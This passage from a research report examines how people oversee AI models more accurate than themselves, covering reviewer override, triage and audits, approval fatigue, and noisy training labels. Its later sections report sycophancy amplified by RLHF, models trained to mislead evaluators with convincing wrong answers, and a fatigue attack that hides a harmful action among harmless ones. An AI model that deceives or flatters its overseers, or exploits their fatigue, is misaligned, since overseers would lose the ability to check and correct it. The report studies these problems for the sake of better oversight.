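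By summer, the best individual bot was about as accurate as a typical Pro, and the bot team matched the Pro team. If a single bot still trailed the Pro team by a few points, as it had in spring, it was in the intermediate regime, but that regime was narrow.

Adding more bots did not help. According to Wilson, a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A median weights every bot equally, so when most of them are weak, it ends up close to a weak bot's forecast.

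How well AI ranks on Metaculus depends heavily on which systems and which people are compared. *AI forecasting in 2026* tracks simple bots, each a general-purpose model with a standard prompt, in the open Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, one bot ranked 33rd against 1,130 human entrants. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it somewhat behind the typical committed entrant. Specialized systems do better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in August 2026. De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen.

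In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind. Recent results are consistent with this, though for the strongest human teams they support "equal" better than "beat". Alexander considers it open whether AI does as well on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Metaculus questions resolve within months, so they don't test how well people or AI forecast over longer periods.

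On at least one task, a single model has beaten a human panel. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared people and 20 models at judging which new ventures would succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than the human panel, the models combined, and the people and models combined. Averaging its judgments with those of the best human expert made them less accurate.

### Physicians, one at a time

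Many widely reported comparisons include no crowd. In October 2026, for example, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported on a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

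These results put the system far above a typical generalist, but they don't show how it compares with a panel of generalists. Suppose 36% of physicians solve each hard case and the rest all give different wrong diagnoses. The most common diagnosis in a large panel would then almost always be right, and the system would be in the intermediate regime. If instead all physicians solve the same 36% of cases and miss the rest, a panel would also be right 36% of the time, and the system would be far above it. If the physicians who miss a case mostly give the same wrong diagnosis, a panel could do worse than its members. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to measure how often physicians make the same mistakes, or have several diagnose each case separately and combine their answers. A panel of specialists would be harder to beat than a panel of generalists.

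### How long the intermediate regime lasts

A model can never estimate a group's opinion better than the whole group can, but better models could outperform any panel that overseers can afford. In the earlier example, a model that is typically off by 22 percentage points is as accurate as a panel of five women. If its error fell to 11 points, it would match a panel of about 20, and at 5 points it would match a panel of 96. Small or very specific groups are the most likely exceptions, because models have less information about them and their members know the group better.

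On labels with a right answer, models may already outperform crowds of ordinary workers as well as individual workers. GPT-4 beat a well-run crowd by two points in 2023, and current models are much stronger. It is less clear how far this extends to panels of experts, because annotation studies rarely include them.

In forecasting, the period in which models outperform individuals but not the crowd has been brief. In 2024, the public's median forecast still beat every model on ForecastBench, and about two years later the best systems matched the superforecaster median. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. The public and superforecaster medians differ by 0.034 in the figures from *AIA Forecaster*, so at that rate a model would take about two years to go from matching the public to matching the superforecasters.

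Human crowds may also improve. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the assistant was instructed to be overconfident. Superforecasters can use the same tools, so new human forecasts may partly reflect the models' abilities. If people with AI help become more accurate than AI alone, systems that have matched today's human crowds could return to the intermediate regime, this time below AI-assisted crowds.

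## Review of single outputs: override, triage and audit

A reviewer who is less accurate than the model may still help, depending on how overseers use the reviewer's judgment. In *override*, the reviewer's answer replaces the model's whenever the two differ. In *triage*, a difference only marks the item for a closer look. In an *audit*, overseers collect verdicts on a sample of outputs to estimate how often the model is right, without changing any answers. A later section covers critique and debate.

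| What the evaluator has to do | Schemes |
|---|---|
| Be more accurate than the model on the item | Override |
| Be informative on average, by objecting more often to wrong outputs than to right ones | Triage, audit |
| Judge something easier than the task itself | Critique, debate |

In the intermediate regime, a single reviewer usually isn't accurate enough to override the model but can still be useful for triage and audits. Suppose the website's reviewer, who is right 70% of the time, and its model, which is right 85% of the time, judge the same 1,000 comments, and the reviewer doesn't see the model's answers. The table gives the results if their errors are independent, and if their errors overlap more, so that both are wrong on 100 comments.

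| | Independent errors | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 595 | 650 |
| Only the model right | 255 | 200 |
| Only the reviewer right | 105 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 100 |
| Chance that the model is wrong if they disagree | 29% | 20% |
| Chance that the model is wrong if they agree | 7% | 13% |

### Giving the reviewer the last word

If the reviewer wins every disagreement, the final answer is always the reviewer's, and accuracy falls from the model's 85% to the reviewer's 70%. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no item, exactly one of them is right, so overrides raise accuracy only if the reviewer is right in more than half of them. If their errors are independent, the model and the reviewer disagree on 360 comments, and the reviewer is right on 105 of these, or 29%.

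Real reviewers usually see the model's answer and often accept it, so they lose less than this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages.

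| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone were better | +0.46 |

AI help improved people's results on average, but where the AI was better than the people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. At classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. In the hotel task, people with the AI did about as well as if they had kept their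 own answer in a random 22% of disagreements and accepted the AI's in the rest.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, but the type of task did. There were losses on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options and a small, statistically uncertain gain on tasks that involved creating content.

The average loss is less settled than these figures suggest. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies, and found a larger loss of −0.35. That figure comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents also searched for the studies and extracted the data, and the human checks on their work were small.

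The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the arithmetic, because a person doing a separate part of the work doesn't overrule a more accurate model.

A strong model sometimes adds little when people make the final decision. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a trial with 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

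### Which overrides help

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies real bail decisions in a large US city, where judges could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. For each judge, it compares the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again with what that rate would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, while releasing the same share of defendants. Keeping the share the same means that a judge does not look worse merely for being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm.

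Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. Both groups overrode it about equally often and for defendants with similar observable characteristics, so Angelova and colleagues conclude that the difference lay in how judges used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

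The best reason to leave the final decision with a person is that the person has information the model lacks. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes warehouse workers who packed orders into smaller boxes than an algorithm had recommended, because the algorithm didn't account for items that could be folded or squeezed. A moderator who has read the whole conversation has the same advantage if the model was given only one comment.

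*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) considers a setting in which the reviewer's aims may differ from the system designer's. It finds that the designer should hand over the decision if and only if the designer would make the same choice as the reviewer after learning what the reviewer knows. A reviewer's private information therefore doesn't justify handing over the decision if the reviewer would use it to make a choice the designer wouldn't.

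People often misjudge when their own information matters. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites experiments in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own knowledge was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. If a reviewer can give the model a fact it lacks, doing so may be safer than overruling the model.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can also help by deciding the items where the model is weak. Suppose the website's model is right on 95% of the comments it is confident about, which are three quarters of the total, and on 55% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 85%. If the reviewer is right 70% of the time on both kinds of comment and decides only the uncertain quarter, accuracy rises to almost 89%.

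Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, built a test of AI systems around this kind of selective review. Sixteen systems answered 750 audit questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and stated their confidence. A reviewer would take over every case below a chosen confidence level. The accuracy of the combination is then

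R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the system keeps, a is its accuracy on those, and h is the reviewer's accuracy on the others. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a target of 76% with statistical confidence, GPT-5.4 had to hand over 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better.

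Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90% and didn't measure it, so no system could be more than 90% reliable under review. They also calculated how low h could go before each system missed the target. If h were 70% and the confidence levels stayed the same, only three of the sixteen systems would meet the target, one of them Sonnet 5. By the formula above, Sonnet 5 and its reviewer would together be right about 80% of the time, although each alone would be right less than 73% of the time. But cases on which a model is unsure may be hard for the reviewer too.

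Override can also be worthwhile despite lowering accuracy if one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose half of comments break the rules, the model and the reviewer make independent errors, and each is as likely to object to a good comment as to miss a bad one. If the site removes a comment when either objects, it misses 4.5% of bad comments instead of 15%, but wrongly removes 40.5% of good ones instead of 15%. Accuracy falls to 77.5%, but if a miss does ten times as much harm as a wrongful removal, total harm still falls by almost half.

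This one-sided veto helps once a miss is about 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful removal. If only a tenth of the comments break the rules, a miss has to be about 22 times as bad, because there are many more good comments to remove by mistake. The site could also make the model more cautious, for instance by lowering the estimated probability of a violation at which it removes a comment. The veto is worth having only if it does better than that.

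When AI agents take actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting files, wrongly allowing an action can do far more harm than wrongly blocking one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a study of approval systems for agents, treats letting through an action that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary check. Turan chose this ratio rather than measuring it, but it shows why an organization might let people stop an agent without letting them approve actions that a more accurate model has blocked.

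### Using disagreement as a warning

In triage, a reviewer's objection prompts a closer look at the comment but doesn't itself change the answer. If the reviewer and the model err independently, a disagreement raises the chance that the model is wrong from 15% to 29%, and agreement lowers it to 7%. The 360 disputed comments contain 105 of the model's 150 errors, so a site that looks more closely at this 36% of comments covers 70% of the errors.

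The gain depends on how accurate the closer look is. If it is right on 90% of the disputed comments, overall accuracy rises from 85% to 91.9%. Checking 360 randomly chosen comments with the same accuracy would raise it only to 86.8%. But if the closer look is one more reviewer who is right 70% of the time, overall accuracy falls to 84.7%, slightly worse than keeping the model's labels unchanged. The closer look must be right on at least 71% of disputed comments to improve on the model. Giving reviewers more time, or using an expert or a panel, might achieve that.

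Shared mistakes weaken triage at every step. If the model and the reviewer are both wrong on 100 comments, their agreement lowers the chance of an error only from 15% to 13%. The disputed comments contain just a third of the model's errors, so even rechecking them with 90% accuracy raises overall accuracy only to 87.5%. If both are wrong on more than about 118 comments, disagreement becomes a sign that the model is right, because the reviewer then objects to a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. A model that learned from people like the reviewer is likely to share some of their mistakes, so estimates that assume independent mistakes are probably too optimistic.

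### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer judges the comment before seeing the model's answer. If the reviewer instead sees the answer first, adopts it on 80% of comments and judges the rest independently, they object to only 7% of comments, and these contain 14% of the model's errors instead of 70%. When the reviewer agrees with the model, the chance that the model is wrong falls only to 13.9%. Override becomes less harmful, with an accuracy of 82%, but mostly because the reviewer changes fewer of the model's answers.

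Experience with a task doesn't reliably protect people from such *overreliance*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real system would mislead radiologists.

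People who check the work of coding agents can also overestimate how carefully they are checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that made a visible check fail. When the checks passed despite a defect, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the problem but misread it.

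Better displays may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

A simple safeguard is to record the reviewer's judgment before showing them the AI's output. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a service in which two people read every mammogram and a third settled their disagreements, all without seeing the AI's output. If they decided not to call a woman back for further tests but the AI flagged her mammogram, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the suspicious areas marked.

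### What triage found in breast screening

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested triage on past mammograms from 50,000 women at two British centers. They replaced the second of the two human readers used in routine screening with Google's AI tool. When the first reader and the AI disagreed, a pair of human readers made the final decision. At one center, pairs also decided cases in which the first reader and the AI both recommended recalling the woman.

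After this final step, called arbitration, the results were at least about as good as with two human readers. The process caught 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0% for two human readers. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers that appeared later, up to the next screening three years on. The arbitrators also reduced false alarms, raising the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%.

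The arbitrators also discarded much of what the AI had added. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 34.0% of the cancers found at the next screening. After arbitration, only 8.1% were still flagged. In all, the arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had rightly called for further tests. Some of those calls were partly luck, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had marked the cancer's location. But in 24 others it had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else.

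Triage had flagged these cases, but the people who made the final decision dismissed them. When a reviewer cannot see what the model has detected, a closer look amounts to another override. Warren and colleagues suggest improving the tool and making it easier to understand why it flags a case.

Disagreements also take time to resolve. At the center that arbitrated only disputed cases, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. The AI halved the number of ordinary readings, so total reading time still fell by about 36%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reported a similar result, with 60.3% more arbitration readings but 32.1% less reading time overall.

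### How much a reviewer can review

If every objection or risky action goes to the same few people, their attention can run out. Turan simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it reaches 20%. If an automatic filter sends 64% of the actions to this reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 57% if the reviewer has to check every action. These rates are high partly because the examples were deliberately difficult and the filter was weak.

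More review makes the simulated system less safe because Turan assumed that the reviewer tires in this way, so the result is not evidence of how quickly real people tire. It does show that an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless requests.

User reports suggest that the underlying problem is real. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent acted on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

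A long record of approvals is poor evidence that a person trusts the agent or has checked its work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. People who approve fewer actions by hand may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been saving their attention for moments when something looked wrong.

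### Estimating accuracy with reviewers who make mistakes

An audit doesn't require a correct verdict on any particular output. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time, and reviewers who are right 70% of the time check a sample of its answers, passing 70% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. They then pass 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 15% = 64% of the answers. Taken at face value, this pass rate makes the model look less accurate than the reviewers.

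Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the correction. If s is the share of right answers that reviewers pass, f the share of wrong answers they pass, and r the overall pass rate, then

model's accuracy = (r − f) / (s − f)

Here the estimate is (0.64 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 85%, which is the model's true accuracy. The *discrimination gap*, s − f, is how much more often reviewers object to wrong outputs than to right ones, so triage depends on it too. A reviewer who passes everything is right about 85% of this model's outputs, but has a gap of zero and is useless for both estimating accuracy and triage.

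The correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies the sampling error in the pass rate by 2.5 and its variance by 6.25. With 1,000 audited outputs, the 95% margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to 7.4. Reducing it to 3 again requires auditing 6,250 outputs.

All this requires knowing s and f. If overseers know only that 64% of outputs passed, the model's accuracy could be almost anything above that, even if they assume that reviewers are equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs.

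| If reviewers are right | a 64% pass rate means the model is right |
|---|---|
| 65% of the time | 97% of the time |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 73% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 100% | 64% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that overseers generally cannot determine a model's accuracy from one fallible verdict per output if they don't know the reviewers' error rates. Overseers need additional assumptions, repeated judgments, or some outputs whose correctness they have established in another way.

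Estimating the error rates takes a lot of expert work. Suppose experts verify 100 right and 100 wrong outputs, and the site uses these to estimate how often its reviewers pass each kind. By Choi and colleagues' formula, the margin of error on the model's accuracy is then at least 19 points, however many outputs the reviewers audit. If the experts had instead verified 200 outputs chosen at random, their verdicts alone would have given the model's accuracy to within 5 points. An audit by weak reviewers therefore makes sense mainly when overseers can reuse the error rates many times.

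Reusing the old error rates is risky because s and f depend on the model as well as the reviewers. In the shared-mistakes column of the first comment table, the reviewer is still right on 70% of comments but agrees with the model on 75%. If agreement counts as a pass, correcting with the old error rates gives the model an accuracy of 112.5%, which is impossible. If the reviewer and the model were both wrong on 60 comments, the result would be a believable 92.5%, and the audit would not show that the true figure was 85%.

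When the reviewer shares the model's mistakes, the reviewer passes 76% of the model's right answers and 67% of its wrong ones. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to about 10, and correcting for these error rates multiplies the variance by about 100. A new model that makes more human-like mistakes could narrow the gap in this way even if the reviewers stay the same, so overseers have to measure the error rates again on the new model's outputs.

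## Training on labels that are worse than the model

Labelers who are less accurate than a model can still improve it if their mistakes are random. A developer may train a reward model on hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and random mistakes mostly cancel out over that many. But if many labelers make the same mistake, the reward model learns it, and reinforcement learning makes it more common in the model's answers.

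### What random errors cost

Suppose a labeler compares two of the model's answers and picks the better one 70% of the time, with errors that are random and equally common on all pairs. Some pairs are close, so even very careful people would choose the first answer only with some probability p. The labeler then chooses it with probability

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.4(p − 0.5)

The errors multiply every answer's lead by 0.4 but never reverse it. If labelers compare all pairs equally often and produce enough labels, the reward model still gives the best answer the highest score.

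Training on labels with errors takes more data. When two answers are close, labelers who are right 70% of the time need to provide 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels as error-free labelers to produce equally precise scores, just as an audit by such reviewers takes 6.25 times as many outputs. Labelers who are right 60% of the time need to provide 25 times as many, and no number of labels is enough if labelers are right only half the time.

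A person whose comparisons improve a model could still make it worse by writing answers for it to imitate. If the model is right 85% of the time and the person's written answers are right 70% of the time, training the model to reproduce them lowers its accuracy to 70%. Sampling at a low temperature recovers the loss only if the person's errors differ from one answer to the next. When the person compares the model's answers, their own answers never enter the training data. If the model answers a question correctly in 85 of 100 attempts, labels that favor the right answer 70% of the time train the reward model to score those 85 higher, and reinforcement learning pushes the share of correct answers towards 100%.

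Random errors can still do harm if they are more common when labelers judge some qualities than others. Suppose labelers prefer a correct answer to an equally clear wrong one 55% of the time, because checking facts is hard, and prefer a clear answer to an equally correct but muddled one 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, correctness is then worth ln(55/45) = 0.20 points of reward and clarity ln(80/20) = 1.39. A clear wrong answer scores 1.19 points more than a muddled correct one, even though labelers usually pick the better answer on each quality. More labels would make these values more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking.

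### How noisy preference data are

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets. The estimates came from Cleanlab, a tool for flagging labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions.

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Labeled examples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
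| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

If 39% of the labels really were wrong, a developer would need about 20 times as many labels as with perfect ones. But many of the flagged labels may be close calls on which reasonable people disagree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. The paper suggests that people often have no real preference about routine answers.

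Cleanlab can also miss errors that labelers share. If nearly all labelers prefer long answers, a model trained on their labels predicts that preference, so the labels match the model's predictions and Cleanlab is unlikely to flag them. A low share of flagged labels is therefore evidence of little random error, but almost no evidence about systematic error.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues measured how many wrong answers training can tolerate. They used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen and Llama models on problems with known answers, and replaced some of the right answers with the model's own most common wrong one. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did about as well as with a correct answer key. Qwen models kept their gains in math and science at 70%, while Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems,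 did worse starting at 50%.

Each problem's wrong answer stayed the same throughout, so repetition could not average out the error. The models may have learned anyway because the same methods lead to the right answers on many problems, while the wrong answers have less in common. The labels may also have mattered little. Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which random or wrong rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones, presumably because the models already had most of the skill.

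The models that tolerated errors had usually seen more relevant material in pretraining, and their written reasoning more often supported their answers. Llama fitted wrong answers almost as quickly as right ones. But after more pretraining on math and fine-tuning on worked solutions, a Llama model improved even when 70% of the answers it was trained on were wrong. The amount of labeler error a developer can tolerate therefore depends on the model as well as the labelers.

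### Shared preferences become the target

Labelers who share even a slight preference can change a model's behavior a great deal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this happens with *sycophancy*, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer y with a probability proportional to

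(starting probability of y) × e^(βr(y))

where r is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes for reward.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and labelers prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 55% of the time. The agreeing answer then earns 0.20 more reward than the correction. The table shows how often the trained model agrees, assuming that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another.

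| Strength of training (β) | Labelers prefer agreement 55% of the time | Labelers prefer correction 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.5% |

A ten-point difference in labelers' preferences determines whether the trained model nearly always agrees or almost never does. Random errors bring both preferences closer to 50%, which slows the change but doesn't reverse it. The result also depends on the starting model. If it agreed with only one false claim in a thousand, training at β = 10 would raise that rate to less than 1%.

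Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor sycophantic answers, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. The more answers the model wrote, the more often the selected answer was sycophantic on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and the less often on the others.

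Human labelers may contribute less to this than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much answers in three preference datasets validated the user. The paper then took the share of comparisons in which people chose the more validating answer and subtracted the share in which they chose the less validating one.

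| Dataset | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement was for agreeing with true claims, where agreeing is right. When the claim was false, the result differed between the two datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that people who label answers to their own questions reward agreement more because they share the misconception in the question. The difference between the datasets fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

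Reward models can exaggerate a preference even before reinforcement learning begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that when only one of two answers in the training data of several reward models contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in jargon and asked three people to judge each pair. The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half the pairs, mostly because they favored jargon more than people did. Even a small bonus for jargon makes a reward model pick the answer with jargon whenever the two are otherwise equal, while a labeler with a slight preference for jargon still often picks the plain one.

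The effect is weaker for lists. Labelers chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time in the training data, and reward models chose it 89.5% of the time in the constructed pairs. But people also liked lists in those pairs, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of the pairs. Replacing human labelers with AI judges doesn't remove bias. When asked to compare answers directly, language models preferred the sycophantic one about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time.

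Developers can try to remove a bias they know about. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the wordy, vague or flattering version was marked as worse, which cut their reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy, though applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one bias redirects training towards others. It cites two methods that made reward less dependent on length but also made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on requests where people wanted a longer answer.

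### The experiment in which wrong answers became more convincing

Training that rewards whatever persuades labelers could produce a model whose errors are harder to spot. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after reinforcement learning from human feedback, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating from evaluators. On a product-recommendation test, the model also made more unverified claims and more often misled with literally true statements.

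Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for programs that passed their two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

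Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. Training barely changed how often the models were right.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
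|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

On stories with the second reward model, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. The evaluators used their full three minutes on stories and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they were not putting in less effort.

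In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the original study's code and found that the set-up had made honest success nearly impossible. The code cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could score arguments only on how good they sounded. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of a realistic design, but their paper had not mentioned the limits.

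Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, the other story experiment or the programming experiment, although they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

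The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading, but good evidence about what happens when the judge providing the reward can't tell right answers from wrong ones. In that case, training can only make answers more convincing. Labelers who are right 70% of the time do provide some reward for being right, but on claims they can't check, they are like a judge who never saw the story.

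### Weaker models as supervisors

Preference labels are only one way to supervise a stronger model. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a capable model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and becomes more accurate than those labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers at OpenAI used small models as stand-ins for people who supervise a more capable AI. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it, the experiment has three steps:

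1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct labels.
2. Use the teacher's labels on new examples to fine-tune a large model, the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how good it could have been.

The *performance gap recovered* is then

(student − teacher) / (large model with correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher is right 70% of the time, the student 85%, and the large model trained on correct labels 95%, the student has recovered 15 of the 25 points between the teacher and that model, or 60%.

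Students as strong as GPT-4 consistently outperformed teachers as weak as GPT-2. One explanation is that the students already had the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the labels only had to show them which task to do. Students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes, which the researchers reduced by rewarding students for confidence in their own predictions. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that as the performance gap between teacher and student widened, students recovered a steadily smaller share of it, which is a poor sign for people supervising models far more capable than themselves.

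### Why a student can avoid its teacher's errors

To outperform its teacher, a student has to disagree with some of the labels it learns from. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) turned this into a theorem for predictions on a numerical scale:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where errors are mean squared differences from the truth, and *misfit* is the mean squared difference between student and teacher. If the teacher's error is 25 and the misfit is 16, the student's error is at most 9. The proof assumes that the student can represent the truth and picks the closest match to the teacher among the functions it can represent. If those functions form a convex set, the truth, the student and the teacher form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality.

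A student can also disagree with its teacher because it has learned badly, so the theorem doesn't imply that disagreement is good in itself. A large network can often fit every label, including the mistakes, which makes both the misfit and the guaranteed gain zero.

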